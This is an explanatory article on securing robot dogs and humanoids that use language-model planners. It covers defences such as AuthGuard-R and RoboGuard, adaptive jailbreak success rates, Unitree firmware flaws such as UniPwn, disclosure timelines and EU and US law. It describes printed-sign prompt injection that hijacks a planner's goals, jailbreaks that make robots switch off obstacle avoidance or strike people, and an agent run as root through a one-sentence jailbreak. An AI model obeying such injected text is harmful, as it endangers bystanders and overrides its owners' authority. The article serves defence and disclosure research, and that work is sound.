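In the simulation, the average response time rose from 5.6 to 6.6 seconds under destructive instructions and to 7.1 seconds under goal hijacking. On the Pioneer it rose by only about 1%. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel more than 6 metres during a 6.6-second wait, so it needs faster software to react when someone steps in front of it.

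The paper's claim of a 325% improvement is easy to misread because it averages relative changes across several measures, some of which started close to zero. In one environment, for example, the attack detection rate rose from 0.02 to 0.44, a relative increase of 2,100%, but more than half of the attacks still went undetected.

### AuthGuard-R: a safe action that nobody authorised

Goal hijacking can happen without any dangerous movement, as when the notice redirects the hospital robot's deliveries. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore treat whether an action is safe separately from whether someone with authority has approved it.

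AuthGuard-R turns the operator's request into a structured mission, which specifies the robot, any numerical limits, an expiry time, and the permitted actions, objects and places. It prompts the operator for any important detail that is missing. The operator then confirms the mission and signs it digitally.

The planner still decides how to carry out the task, but AuthGuard-R compares every action it proposes with the signed mission. A separate gate checks physical safety. The robot acts only if

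authorised(action) ∧ safe(action),

where ∧ means "and". In the hospital, the planner may read the notice and propose the new station, but that station isn't in the signed mission, so the gate rejects the action. If the notice turns out to be genuine, the operator can sign a new mission. The price of this protection is a delay whenever plans change for a good reason.

Text from the camera can still tell the planner that a corridor is blocked, for example, but it can't change the destination.

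The researchers first constructed eleven unauthorised but physically safe actions. A safety check alone passed all eleven, while the two gates together rejected them all and accepted seven legitimate actions. In the live trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that the planners proposed, 23 from Claude and 86 from Qwen, so it worked even with a planner that proposed many of them.

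A perfect score is less surprising here than it would be for a language model, because the gate compares fields in a form, and a program that does this correctly should do so every time. A mistake during development is more informative. The researchers forgot to specify that the robot could return to base only when its battery was low, so the gate accepted an unauthorised return because the signed mission allowed it. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. AuthGuard-R thus moves much of the responsibility from the planner to whoever writes and confirms the mission.

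This defence doesn't stop an operator who signs a harmful mission. It can reject a false change of destination, but it can't make a planner continue after false warnings have led it to stop. The seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often it would refuse real work. The researchers haven't yet tested it with a simulated or physical robot or measured the delay it adds.

Confirming a structured mission seems practical for hospital deliveries, but it would be tiresome for a family that wants its robot dog to come over and shake hands.

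### What if the attacker knows about the defence?

A defence may stop existing attacks but fail once attackers adapt to it. RoboGuard had the most thorough test of this. The researchers ran the RoboPAIR attack directly against the guarded planner and gave RoboPAIR increasing amounts of information about RoboGuard.

| What the attacker could see | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Whether RoboGuard had blocked the plan | 2.5% |
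| The decision and the robot's map | 2.9% |
| The decision, constraints and reasoning | 3.8% |
| All of these | 5.2% |

The best-informed attacker succeeded in about 11 of 210 trials. This was roughly twice the rate of the attacker who prepared prompts without access to RoboGuard, but still a small fraction of the rate without a guard. The best-informed attacker was an automated program that had five rounds per attempt and could read the map but not falsify it. A patient human expert, or someone who could mislead the robot's camera, might do better.

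The evidence for the other three defences is weaker. Obi and colleagues didn't test SafeGate against a deliberate attacker. A jailbreak test would be particularly useful because SafeGate's first stage reads the user's command, whereas RoboGuard shields its model from it. Zhang and colleagues varied how often they injected instructions, but their attacks didn't adapt to the defence. The adaptive attacks on AuthGuard-R used the planner's replies, but not the gate's rules or its reasons for rejecting an action. AuthGuard-R's security proofs do assume an attacker who controls the planner and may know how the policy is structured, but they can't rule out programming errors.

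Many defences have never run on a physical robot. In a table of defence studies up to August 2026, Liu and colleagues list SELP and several others as tested only in simulation, though a few, such as *Plug in the Safety Chip*, also used a real robot.

### Protecting the rest of the machine

All four defences assume that attackers can't alter the software that does the checking. Chepuri and Srivastava exclude attackers who tamper with the gate or send commands directly to the motors, and Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks on firmware. This assumption doesn't hold for robots with the flaws behind UniPwn.

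The table below matches known flaws with ordinary protections. The matches are based on how the flaws work, not on experiments with protected robots.

| Protection | What it would have stopped or limited | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated DDS messages | Strangers storing programs on a Go2 over the network; false LiDAR messages from outside | Jailbreaks; programs that misuse valid credentials |
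| A separate key for each robot | Use of one extracted Bluetooth key on every Unitree robot | Attacks by someone who obtains that robot's key |
| Signed updates | Forged Unitree firmware | Flaws or hidden functions in the maker's own firmware |
| An isolated network | Remote access to the Go1 through CloudSail; attacks on the Vision 60 from a shared network | Bluetooth, speech and printed signs |
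| Hardware speed limits and stops | Fast collisions, even after an attacker gains root access | Spying; injuries at low speed |

DDS has a security extension that gives each program its own certificate, so that other programs can check who sent a message. It can also encrypt messages, which would prevent other devices on the network from listening through the G1's microphones. Limiting each program's permissions is as important as checking its identity. If the chat program may publish speech but not motor commands, an attacker who takes over only that program can't use its credentials to move the robot. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend such protection alongside AuthGuard-R, since a correctly signed message can still contain an unauthorised mission.

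If Unitree had run the chat agent and the owner's block programs under restricted operating system accounts, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to control the whole machine.

Giving each robot its own key helps only if the maker guards the keys, which Unitree failed to do before UniBLEed. The maker also has to fix the underlying errors, because anyone who had a robot's key could still use UniPwn's command injection on it.

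Signatures have a similar gap, because an old firmware version with a known flaw, like the one Laflamme installed on his Go2, would still have a valid signature. To block such downgrades, a robot needs to store the lowest version it may install where an attacker can't reset it. It should also verify its software at every start, because an attacker with root access could otherwise change the installed firmware without going through the update process.

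Isolating the network is the one protection in the table that owners can arrange themselves. They can put the robot on its own Wi-Fi network and block connections from other devices. Blocking internet access as well would disable a cloud-based language model, so a robot that uses one needs a firewall that lets it contact only the necessary servers. A home router can't control a robot's mobile connection, which the owner would have to switch off separately.

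### Limits that software can't remove

A separate controller can measure a robot's speed and cut power to the motors when it exceeds a fixed limit. If the main computer can't change the limit or the controller's software, an attacker with root access to that computer can't either.

An emergency stop should work independently of the software and radio link that an attacker may control. A button in the phone app relies on both, and a flaw in the Vision 60's app gives strangers access to the emergency stop. A button on the robot's body is harder to interfere with, but someone has to get close to a moving machine to press it. A separate remote control avoids this problem, but it must authenticate its signal, or anyone with a suitable transmitter could stop the robot.

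Cutting the power usually brings a wheeled robot to rest on level ground, but it may make a standing robot dog collapse, perhaps onto a child or down a staircase. Lowering the dog gently requires working motors, so it needs a small independent controller that can fold the legs without the main computer. Even a well-designed stop doesn't prevent the camera from recording while the robot lies on the floor.

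### Are any of these defences on the market?

None of the four papers on planner defences reports that a manufacturer has built the proposed defence into a robot on sale. Zhang and colleagues have published their software, so a laboratory that writes its own planner could adapt it. Go2 owners have no documented way to insert a check between Unitree's planner and the robot's movements, so Unitree would have to add the check.

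The protections known to have reached customers are fixes to conventional software, such as Unitree's changes to the Go2's DDS interface and cloud. These fixes close particular routes into the robot, but they don't check whether the language model's plans are safe.

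## What happens after a flaw is found?

Unitree's repairs to the Go2 and to its cloud servers both followed a private report from a researcher. In this approach, called *coordinated disclosure*, researchers tell the maker about a flaw first and publish after a fix or an agreed period. The maker gets time to protect its customers before attackers can read about the flaw, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to hurry.

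### From a private report to publication

Laflamme's dated record of what happened to the two Go2 flaws is a good example of the process when the maker cooperates.

He and his fellow researcher found the first flaw on 26 October 2025. Three days later they emailed Unitree to ask how it wanted to receive the report. Unitree replied the next day, and the researchers sent the technical details and a video.

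The maker then has to confirm the flaw, usually by reproducing it. Unitree first asked the researchers to try their attack on a newer firmware version, 1.1.11. The attack no longer worked on an ordinary Go2 with that version, but the researchers found the second flaw while trying it. Unitree reproduced the first flaw on 10 November and the second on 18 November.

The repair took longer. On 30 December the researchers sent Unitree what Laflamme calls a 60-day disclosure notice. Unitree said then that it had released one fix and was working on another. Laflamme's record lists the same CVE number for both, so it is unclear which flaw was fixed first. Unitree released version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026, and Laflamme published his account two days later, about four months after the first email.

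Private reports sometimes leak. On 6 November, a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted the Go2 report on X. Laflamme and his colleague had given the report's web address only to Unitree, so the leak probably began there. Laflamme thinks the person who posted it made an honest mistake. The post disappeared the next day, but the flaw remained unfixed for more than three months.

### Who assigns CVE numbers?

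The CVE programme authorises many organisations to assign numbers, including makers, security companies, public agencies such as INCIBE, and volunteer groups such as AHA! (Austin Hackers Anonymous). A researcher can therefore try another organisation if one is slow. Laflamme tried to get numbers for the Go2 flaws in early January 2026. He still had none on 20 February, when he asked the security firm VulnCheck, which reserved two within hours. VulnCheck later published an advisory on his Bluetooth attack on the G1.

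A reserved CVE number is a placeholder that researchers and makers can use in their correspondence. The public entry stays empty until publication. INCIBE reserved CVE-2026-12989, for a flaw in the Vision 60's app, on 23 June 2026 and published it on 27 July. For the robot's unprotected tablet link, Arawa's *Improper Authentication vulnerability in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) gives a reservation date of 16 April 2025, six months before INCIBE's advisory. Organisations can reserve numbers in batches, so these dates don't prove when INCIBE or Ghost Robotics learned of the flaws.

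A CVE number is evidence that someone has described a flaw, but the maker doesn't have to agree that the flaw exists, and there doesn't have to be a fix. According to GCVE's *Unitree Multiple Robotic Products Command Injection* (2025), the entry for one of the UniPwn flaws appeared on 26 September 2025, six days after the researchers published the attack.

### How long did the repairs take?

| Case | First report | Maker's reply | Repair | Publication |
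|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudSail, Go1 | Public hint on X, December 2023 | Public statement in 2025 | Access key withdrawn more than a year after the hint | CVE entry in 2025 |
| UniPwn, several Unitree robots | 14 May 2025 | May 2025; silence after 25 July | Most fixes "completed" by 29 September 2025, according to Unitree; flaw still present about a week later | 20 September 2025 |
| Two flaws in the Go2 | 29 October 2025 | 30 October 2025 | Version 1.1.13, 24 February 2026; finder did not test it | 26 February 2026 |
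| UniBLEed, G1 EDU | About May 2026 | Date not public | Cloud: between 1 July and 6 August 2026. Firmware 1.5.5.0: reportedly 1 September, not checked by the finder | 27 August 2026 |
| Vision 60, first three flaws | Not public | None public | None reported | 17 October 2025 |
| Vision 60, three flaws in the app | Not public | None public | None according to INCIBE; another tracker lists a patch | 27 July 2026 |

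As far as the public record shows, the CloudSail case began without coordinated disclosure. According to heise, the first warning was a researcher's post on X, which anyone could read while the key still worked. Axios reports that the two researchers who later documented the flaw found robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon that could have been vulnerable at some point. The researchers tested the attack only on each other's robots.

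Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn 129 days after their first message, and Laflamme published the Go2 flaws after 120. The waits were similar in length but went differently.

### What contact came before UniPwn?

Makris found the command injection on 14 April 2025, and Severov had a working attack eleven days later. In *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis*, Makris and Finisterre (2025) give their own account of what followed.

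On 14 May, Finisterre contacted Unitree through LinkedIn, GitHub and an email to more than a dozen addresses, including those of the sales and personnel departments. In the subject line, Finisterre bluntly called the email a "first, and last attempt" to report a flaw, but the researchers say the company had ignored earlier reports for years. Unitree replied that it might offer rewards for such reports in the future. Two weeks later it created an email address for security reports.

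The researchers then proposed an in-person demonstration or the loan of a robot, and Unitree turned down both. On 26 June it asked for more time. On 20 July it acknowledged that the G1 had known vulnerabilities but said that fixing them would "require full system iteration taking quarters or years". It also mentioned a forthcoming public portal for security reports. The researchers heard nothing after 25 July.

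Makris had published the shared Bluetooth keys on X in July, perhaps while the correspondence was still going on. The full attack followed on 20 September.

According to the researchers' own dates, Unitree acknowledged their report in July and gave a repair timeline of "quarters or years", which is of little use to someone who owns a vulnerable robot. PC Gamer's *horrible news exploit found in humanoid robots* nevertheless repeats the researchers' claim that the company gave neither an acknowledgment nor a timeline. The researchers' account also doesn't record whether or when they gave Unitree the full technical details, so the company may have been negotiating without them.

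This only partly excuses the company. It knew that experienced researchers had found something serious, and it could have accepted one of their offers to demonstrate it.

### Is there a fix for the Vision 60?

INCIBE has coordinated the publication of two sets of flaws in Ghost Robotics' robot, the first in October 2025 and the second in July 2026. The first set included the unprotected link to the tablet, physical ports that anyone could connect to, and login details stored in the app. Two of the researchers who found these flaws, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio, also worked on the second set. According to both advisories, no solution has been reported.

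vuln.today's *Vision 60* marks the three later flaws as patched and mentions a patch from the maker for one of them. However, it doesn't give a fixed version or link the claim to any announcement by Ghost Robotics. It also describes 5.5.0 as a version of the robot's firmware, when it is a version of the app. The official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), agrees with INCIBE that there is no reported solution.

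The tracker is probably wrong, but Ghost Robotics could have released a fix without telling INCIBE. Operators should ask the company for the corrected version's number before relying on a fix. INCIBE's advisories don't include the date Ghost Robotics received the reports or its reply, so readers can't tell from them whether the company ignored the researchers or is working on a repair.

### Has Unitree's conduct improved?

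Unitree now communicates better with at least some researchers. According to Makris and Finisterre, the security firm Darknavy got no response when it reported a flaw in 2022. In its statement to Axios about CloudSail, Unitree blamed hackers who had "illegally obtained" the key.

After UniPwn became public, Unitree took a milder tone. IEEE Spectrum quotes its statement of 29 September 2025, which credits "some users" with discovering the problems and says the company "immediately began addressing these concerns". That is hard to reconcile with the four months that had passed since the first report. Unitree also reported that most repairs were finished, which is odd because in July it had expected them to take quarters or years. Perhaps the statement referred to other, easier repairs, since it didn't name any flaws. AHA!'s check in early October supports this reading, because UniPwn still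 worked.

A month after the statement, Unitree answered Laflamme within a day. On 19 November it opened the portal it had promised, the Unitree Security Response Center. Laflamme describes its staff as prompt and respectful but thinks there are too few of them.

Unitree has also started paying *bug bounties*, rewards for researchers who report flaws. Paganini quotes Laflamme's record of a $5,000 payment on 6 August 2026, with $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the chat flaw. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives a total of $6,700 without explaining the difference. Either sum is modest for about three months of work on a $20,000 robot.

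Laflamme had already praised Unitree's security team in February, and his account of the Go2 flaws mentions no payment. This matters because a researcher who has received money from a company may be inclined to praise it.

Repairs have been less consistent. Unitree took about two months to add the missing ownership check to its cloud service, which protected every owner at once. SharkNinja could also repair its robot vacuums from the cloud in July 2026, without customers installing anything. Firmware changes take longer to write, test and distribute.

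G1 owners have also struggled to find out whether they have the right firmware. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fixed version and asked Unitree for one. On 2 September, Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems, but that it was unclear whether customers could get them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December that version 1.5.5.0 had come out on 1 September. A short public notice from Unitree listing each flaw and the version that fixes it would have told owners which firmware they needed.

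There are other reasons for caution. Nearly all the evidence of better conduct comes from Laflamme. AHA! still expected hostility from Unitree in February 2026, when it published the flaw in the company's update packages without warning it first. Laflamme also says Unitree will probably not fix the messaging flaw in the Go2 EDU, though that could change.

### Why a jailbreak rarely gets a CVE number

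Before publishing the RoboPAIR attack, Robey and colleagues sent a draft of their paper to leading AI companies and to NVIDIA, Clearpath and Unitree. Penn Engineering, where they worked, said it was cooperating with the companies to improve how they test the safety of their AI. A search found no public reply from the three makers and no announcement of a fix. Unitree could have changed the Go2's system prompt or switched models without telling anyone, because the language model runs on a remote server.

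This notice resembles coordinated disclosure, but the later steps don't work well for a jailbreak. A CVE entry normally names a product, the affected versions and the type of error. The Go2's language model can change while its firmware version stays the same. An attack may also work one day and fail the next, or work only if the user mentions a film. An entry for a single wording would therefore be of little use, and one broad enough to cover every wording would record little more than the fact that the robot uses a language model.

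It is often unclear whether a jailbreak breaks a security rule. The UniPwn exploit breaks one because it gives a stranger powers that only the owner should have. But a user who jailbreaks a Go2 into walking forward and sitting down could have ordered both movements anyway. It is hard to describe in a vulnerability catalogue entry the purpose and surroundings that make those movements harmful.

A jailbreak is also harder to fix than a coding error such as UniPwn's command injection, which has a well-known remedy. The supplier of a language model can train it to refuse the prompts in a published paper, but users can try other wordings, and nobody can test them all. If the supplier makes the model much stricter, it may also refuse harmless requests, such as walking across a room.

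Some jailbreaks expose an ordinary software flaw. Darknavy's one-sentence attack on the G1 depended on an agent that could run system commands as root. Unitree can fix that in code, and the flaw would fit well in a CVE entry.

### Who should repair a jailbroken robot?

Three parties may share the responsibility. The model supplier trains the language model, the robot maker builds the machine, and the *integrator* connects the two. For the Jackal, these were OpenAI, Clearpath and a group of researchers. Clearpath received the draft paper but could do little about the flaw because it had not made the planner. OpenAI could train GPT-4o to refuse more requests, but people also used the same model to write film scripts, and the model had no reliable information about who was standing near the robot.

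The researchers were in the best position to act, since they could restrict the functions, change the system prompt or put a guard such as RoboGuard between the planner and the robot's controls. If a company buys a robot from one firm and a model from another, this job would fall to whoever connected them, possibly a contractor who has since left.

Responsibility is clearer for the Go2, because Unitree both makes the robot and integrates the GPT model into it, although Unitree still depends on another company to train the model. NVIDIA could release a safer version of Dolphins, but it can't withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded.

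A report about a jailbreak should therefore go to all the companies involved, as this one did. Each company may wait for another to act. But if somebody finds a good defence for a cloud-based planner, Unitree could deliver it to every connected Go2 at once.

### Should researchers publish a working exploit?

Researchers disagree about whether to publish an *exploit*, a program or set of inputs that uses a flaw, when the maker is silent or owners have no update to install. Fixes for robots can take a long time. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the Robotic Hacking Community found confirmed fixes for 90% of its records on AI software and about half of its records on robots.

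Hackaday makes the usual argument that, if private contact fails, publishing a flaw can warn people and show them how to protect themselves. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he and Finisterre had tried to warn Nottinghamshire Police before publishing UniPwn, but that the police ignored them. Researchers also have no list of a maker's customers, so a public announcement may be the only way to reach most owners.

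This argument supports a public warning, which doesn't need to include a working exploit. There are further arguments for publishing the exploit itself:

- Outsiders can use it to check whether an update really removes the flaw. This is particularly useful if the maker claims to have finished most of its repairs without saying which.
- It can help researchers find other flaws. Laflamme used UniPwn to get into his Go2, and the flaws he found there led to a firmware update.
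- Some owners want more control over their robots. Hackaday mentions an earlier security hole that let Go1 owners use features of the more expensive models for free.

Darknavy's speakers at the Chaos Communication Congress gave a similar reason for presenting their attacks on Unitree's humanoids. They wrote in their abstract that they hope to give manufacturers a roadmap for stronger designs and give researchers and consumers the knowledge to assess robots.

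Publication may also put pressure on the maker. Unitree broke about two months of silence with a public statement nine days after the UniPwn release, and it opened its portal two months later. But it had already mentioned the portal in July and advertised a job for security staff, so the exploit may only have sped up work already under way.

The main argument against publication is that an exploit also helps attackers, including those who could not have written it themselves. Besides restarting a robot, the package that Makris and Finisterre describe could search for nearby robots and let the user enable remote login or run other commands. It also came with an Android app. Unitree's customers had no fix at the time.

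Most owners could do little with the warning. Mayoral-Vilches advised them to isolate the robot's Wi-Fi and turn off its Bluetooth, but he added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." That may be realistic for a university laboratory, but not for a family with a Go2. Because the flaw is wormable, people who never heard about it would also bear some of the risk.

Researchers can compromise by publishing a description and a workaround first, and the exploit only after a fix. INCIBE's advisories on the Vision 60 describe the flaws without attack code, and vuln.today listed no public exploit for the later three. This gives attackers less help, but no fix has been reported. A skilled attacker may also be able to rebuild an exploit from a good description. In the case of UniPwn, the keys had already been public since July.

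A fixed publication date can help if both sides keep talking. Laflamme waited to publish UniBLEed until Unitree had repaired its cloud service, which blocked the Bluetooth attack he had demonstrated. But he published five days before the reported release of the new firmware. The chat flaw didn't depend on the cloud, so someone on a nearby network could still have used it. If Laflamme knew the update was so close, waiting another week would have been better for owners.

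None of the works on UniPwn documents criminal use of the published exploit, and it is unknown how many owners isolated their robots because of the announcement. On the available evidence, Makris and Finisterre had good reason to warn the public after Unitree stopped replying, but releasing a convenient app while owners still had no update is harder to justify.

Keeping a jailbreak secret helps less, since simple rewordings often work too. Robey and colleagues argue that chatbots became more resistant because researchers published attacks on them, and they expect the same openness to help robots. Penn Engineering likewise argued that finding a system's weaknesses makes it safer. That depends on someone using the findings. Robey's co-author George Pappas says in a later Penn Engineering announcement, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, that alignment research has made substantial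 progress with chatbots but not with robots.

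## What does the law require of makers and buyers?

When researchers reported UniPwn in 2025, Unitree could largely decide how quickly to respond. In the European Union, robot makers must now report attacks on their products, and requirements for safe design and repair will take effect in stages until 2028. The United States mainly restricts robots based on where companies build them.

### Reporting attacks in the European Union

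The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks, including robot dogs. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

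Suppose Unitree learns at 10 a.m. on a Monday that thieves are using a Bluetooth flaw to take over Go2s. It must send the warning by 10 a.m. on Tuesday and the details by 10 a.m. on Thursday. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Ravia and Hammer (2026) explain in *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*.

The reporting duty also covers robots that makers sold before the Act. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) adds that the duty continues after a maker stops supporting a product, and that a customer's complaint or a news report can start the reporting deadline running. Makers don't have to search their old products for attacks they haven't heard of.

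Under the Act, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Most of the discoveries by Makris, Laflamme and other researchers were demonstrations, so they would not have triggered this duty. A separate duty covers severe security incidents, such as a break-in at the server that distributes a maker's updates.

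The Act's main product rules apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect them against unauthorised access, repair flaws without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. These rules address mistakes like Unitree's shared keys much more directly than the reporting duty does. Until they apply, the Act may require a maker to report an attack but not to repair the flaw.

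### A robot dog sold in February 2027

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. EU product law applies to each unit based on when it first reaches the EU market, so a Go2 that Unitree first supplies there in February 2027 must comply even though the model is older.

The Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation. Makers must also protect safety-critical software against corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of changes to that software.

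The Radio Equipment Directive has also required makers of internet-connected radio equipment to protect networks and personal data since August 2025. These requirements provide some protection until the Cyber Resilience Act's product rules apply.

| Company | Main duties in February 2027 | Duties that start later |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents; meet the machinery and radio equipment rules | Secure design, repairs and updates from 11 December 2027; AI requirements for machinery from 2 August 2028 |
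| Importer | Check that the maker has assessed the robot, given it the CE mark and supplied the required documents | Check compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act and tell the maker about flaws from 11 December 2027 |
| Integrator | Take on the maker's duties if it sells the robot under its own name or substantially modifies it | The later duties of a maker, if it has that role |

The CE mark is the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. An importer doesn't have to report attacks to ENISA, but it takes on the maker's duties if it puts its own brand on the robot.

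An integrator may count as a maker, depending on what it changes. A shop that only enters the customer's Wi-Fi password does not, but a company that adds a language-model planner and an arm might if the original maker did not foresee the change and it creates a hazard that requires new protective measures. The company would then have to assess the modified robot's safety and could not rely on Unitree's paperwork alone.

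Both laws exempt equipment designed specifically for military use, so they may not cover a Vision 60 built for an army. An ordinary Go2 doesn't become exempt just because a police force buys it.

### The postponed AI rules

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including some that act as safety components in machines. These requirements were due to begin in August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

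Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the European Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into machinery law in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028. A robot dog sold in February 2027 therefore doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

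Even after 2028, the rules may not cover the language model that chooses the robot's actions. A model that detects people so that the robot can stop is probably a safety component, but a chat assistant that chooses between walking and dancing probably isn't. The assistant on the Go2 that Robey and colleagues tested could switch off obstacle avoidance, so a regulator who assessed only the obstacle detector would miss an obvious way to defeat it.

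### Does a jailbreak count as a flaw in law?

Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the Machinery Regulation mentions jailbreaks or prompt injection. Whether they cover such attacks depends on how regulators and courts interpret their more general terms.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't require a CVE number or a coding error, so it seems broad enough to include a planner that obeys a stranger's printed sign. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities is narrower. It applies only when someone exploits them without the owner's permission, so it doesn't cover owners who jailbreak their own robots.

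| Event | Must the maker report it under the Cyber Resilience Act? | Does the Machinery Regulation require protection against it? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal takes over someone's robot through Bluetooth and drives it into a person | Yes, once the maker has reliable evidence | Yes, if the attack was reasonably foreseeable |
| A stranger's sign makes the robot hit someone | Probably | Probably |
| A stranger's sign sends the robot to the wrong room, with no danger | Probably | No |
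| An owner jailbreaks the robot and makes it hit someone | Probably not | Not under the rule on malicious third parties |
| A researcher jailbreaks their own robot in a laboratory | No | Not in itself, but publication makes similar attacks foreseeable |

The Cyber Resilience Act may not cover a language model that runs outside the robot. It covers remote processing that the product needs for one of its functions, if the maker designed the software or is responsible for its development. Unitree's own servers probably qualify, but a GPT model that another company developed may not. Unitree would still be responsible for the software on the robot that runs code from the model.

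The Act bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If every known jailbreak counts as one, it could be impossible to legally sell a robot with a language-model planner. The Act links this requirement to the maker's risk assessment, so a more workable reading is that the maker must limit what a jailbroken planner can do.

The Machinery Regulation applies to hazardous situations, whatever the method of attack. Researchers have published jailbreaks for robots since 2024, so it is hard to argue that such attacks are unforeseeable. A maker doesn't need a perfect language model to comply. But because the regulation covers hazardous situations, it does little against a jailbroken robot that secretly films people.

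Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to addressing these attacks explicitly. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour, and it mentions inputs designed to make a model err. This requirement will apply to robots only if the Commission adds it to machinery law and the planner counts as a safety component.

### New foreign robots in the United States

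Most electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before companies can sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026, the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses a national security risk. New models of listed equipment can't get this approval. Owners can keep their robots, and shops can go on selling models approved earlier (FCC, 2026).

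According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the definition covers mobile ground robots that weigh over 4.4 pounds (2 kg) and have a sensor, a network connection and controlling software. A new robot dog like the Go2 would qualify. A robot counts as "foreign-produced" if it isn't manufactured in the United States or if American components make up 65% or less of its total component cost. For example, an American-built robot dog with $10,000 of parts counts as foreign-produced if $4,000 of that is for foreign motors and batteries.

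The threshold rises in 2029. Sidley puts the new figure at 75%, citing the federal procurement rule, while K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) puts it at 70%. Sidley's figure seems more reliable because it matches the rule that the definition refers to.

The listing could have made existing robots less secure, because FCC rules no longer allow even minor changes to equipment on the list. The same day, the FCC therefore issued a waiver that permits security updates until at least 1 January 2029. Buyers who use a robot after that date may not be able to get security updates for it.

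Makers can ask the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028. By late October 2026, the department had exempted products from at least seven companies, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). Several of the companies were American, and none of those named was Chinese. Applicants must submit a plan to move production to the United States. Moving production could make supplies more secure, but it doesn't show that a robot checks who is sending it commands.

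The listing includes no test for jailbreaks or ordinary software flaws. The definition mentions AI model weights, but an approved American robot could still have a planner that is easy to jailbreak. American makers can also make basic security mistakes. Ghost Robotics, for example, left the control link in its Vision 60 unprotected.

### Limits on government buyers

The FCC's listing doesn't affect purchases by the federal government. Congress has considered separate limits:

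- The U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) would ban federal agencies from buying or operating certain ground robots. FDD's *As Chinese Robotics Industry Surges, Senate Considers Limited Federal Procurement Ban* (2026) says the bill would also prevent the use of federal funds for such purchases, so it might affect a local police force that pays with a federal grant.
- The House of Representatives passed a ban on military use of Chinese robots in July 2026, as Chen (2026) reports in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*. It was apparently part of the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating in November.
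- The GUARD Act, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports*, would have security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from countries the United States considers adversaries. The FCC's broader listing has already achieved part of its purpose.

A police force in the United States can therefore still buy an older Chinese model unless another rule forbids it. The FCC notes that the cybersecurity agency CISA encourages organisations to use the Covered List when assessing risks. The list is of limited help in choosing a robot dog because it doesn't show which models have secure updates or a reliable emergency stop.

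On 28 October 2026, President Trump also declared imports of robots and industrial machinery a threat to national security. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that the declaration could lead to tariffs or quotas but has not yet changed any import duties. Officials must report on negotiations with trading partners by about 26 April 2027.

### Are limits on Chinese robots justified?

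The national-security case is based on known flaws and concern about who controls the maker. K&L Gates reports that the government's findings cite UniPwn, as well as an apparent backdoor in robot dogs and a flaw that gave outsiders access to thousands of home robots. These examples don't show that the Chinese government used the flaws.

A government's control over the maker is a stronger reason to consider a robot's origin. In Demaitre (2026), *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports*, robotics adviser Robert Little attributes the broad ban to concern about the Chinese government's authority over companies in China. A government that could force a maker to send a harmful update would not need to break into the robot, because even a robot with no known flaws installs its maker's official updates. This argument doesn't explain why the FCC also restricts robots from South Korea or Germany.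 The broader rule makes more sense as a way to build up American production.

Makers disagree about the listing, depending on their interests. The head of Standard Bots, an American manufacturer, strongly supports the listing, which restricts some of the company's foreign competitors. China accused the United States of protectionism, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Demaitre quotes no response from Unitree.

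Georg Stieler, a robotics adviser whom Demaitre also quotes, warns that start-ups and researchers could lose access to future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. The FCC has also proposed cutting the import allowance for research and development from 4,000 foreign-produced robots to 40. Reduced access could also harm security research, which depends on affordable robots. The effect should be gradual while existing models remain on sale.

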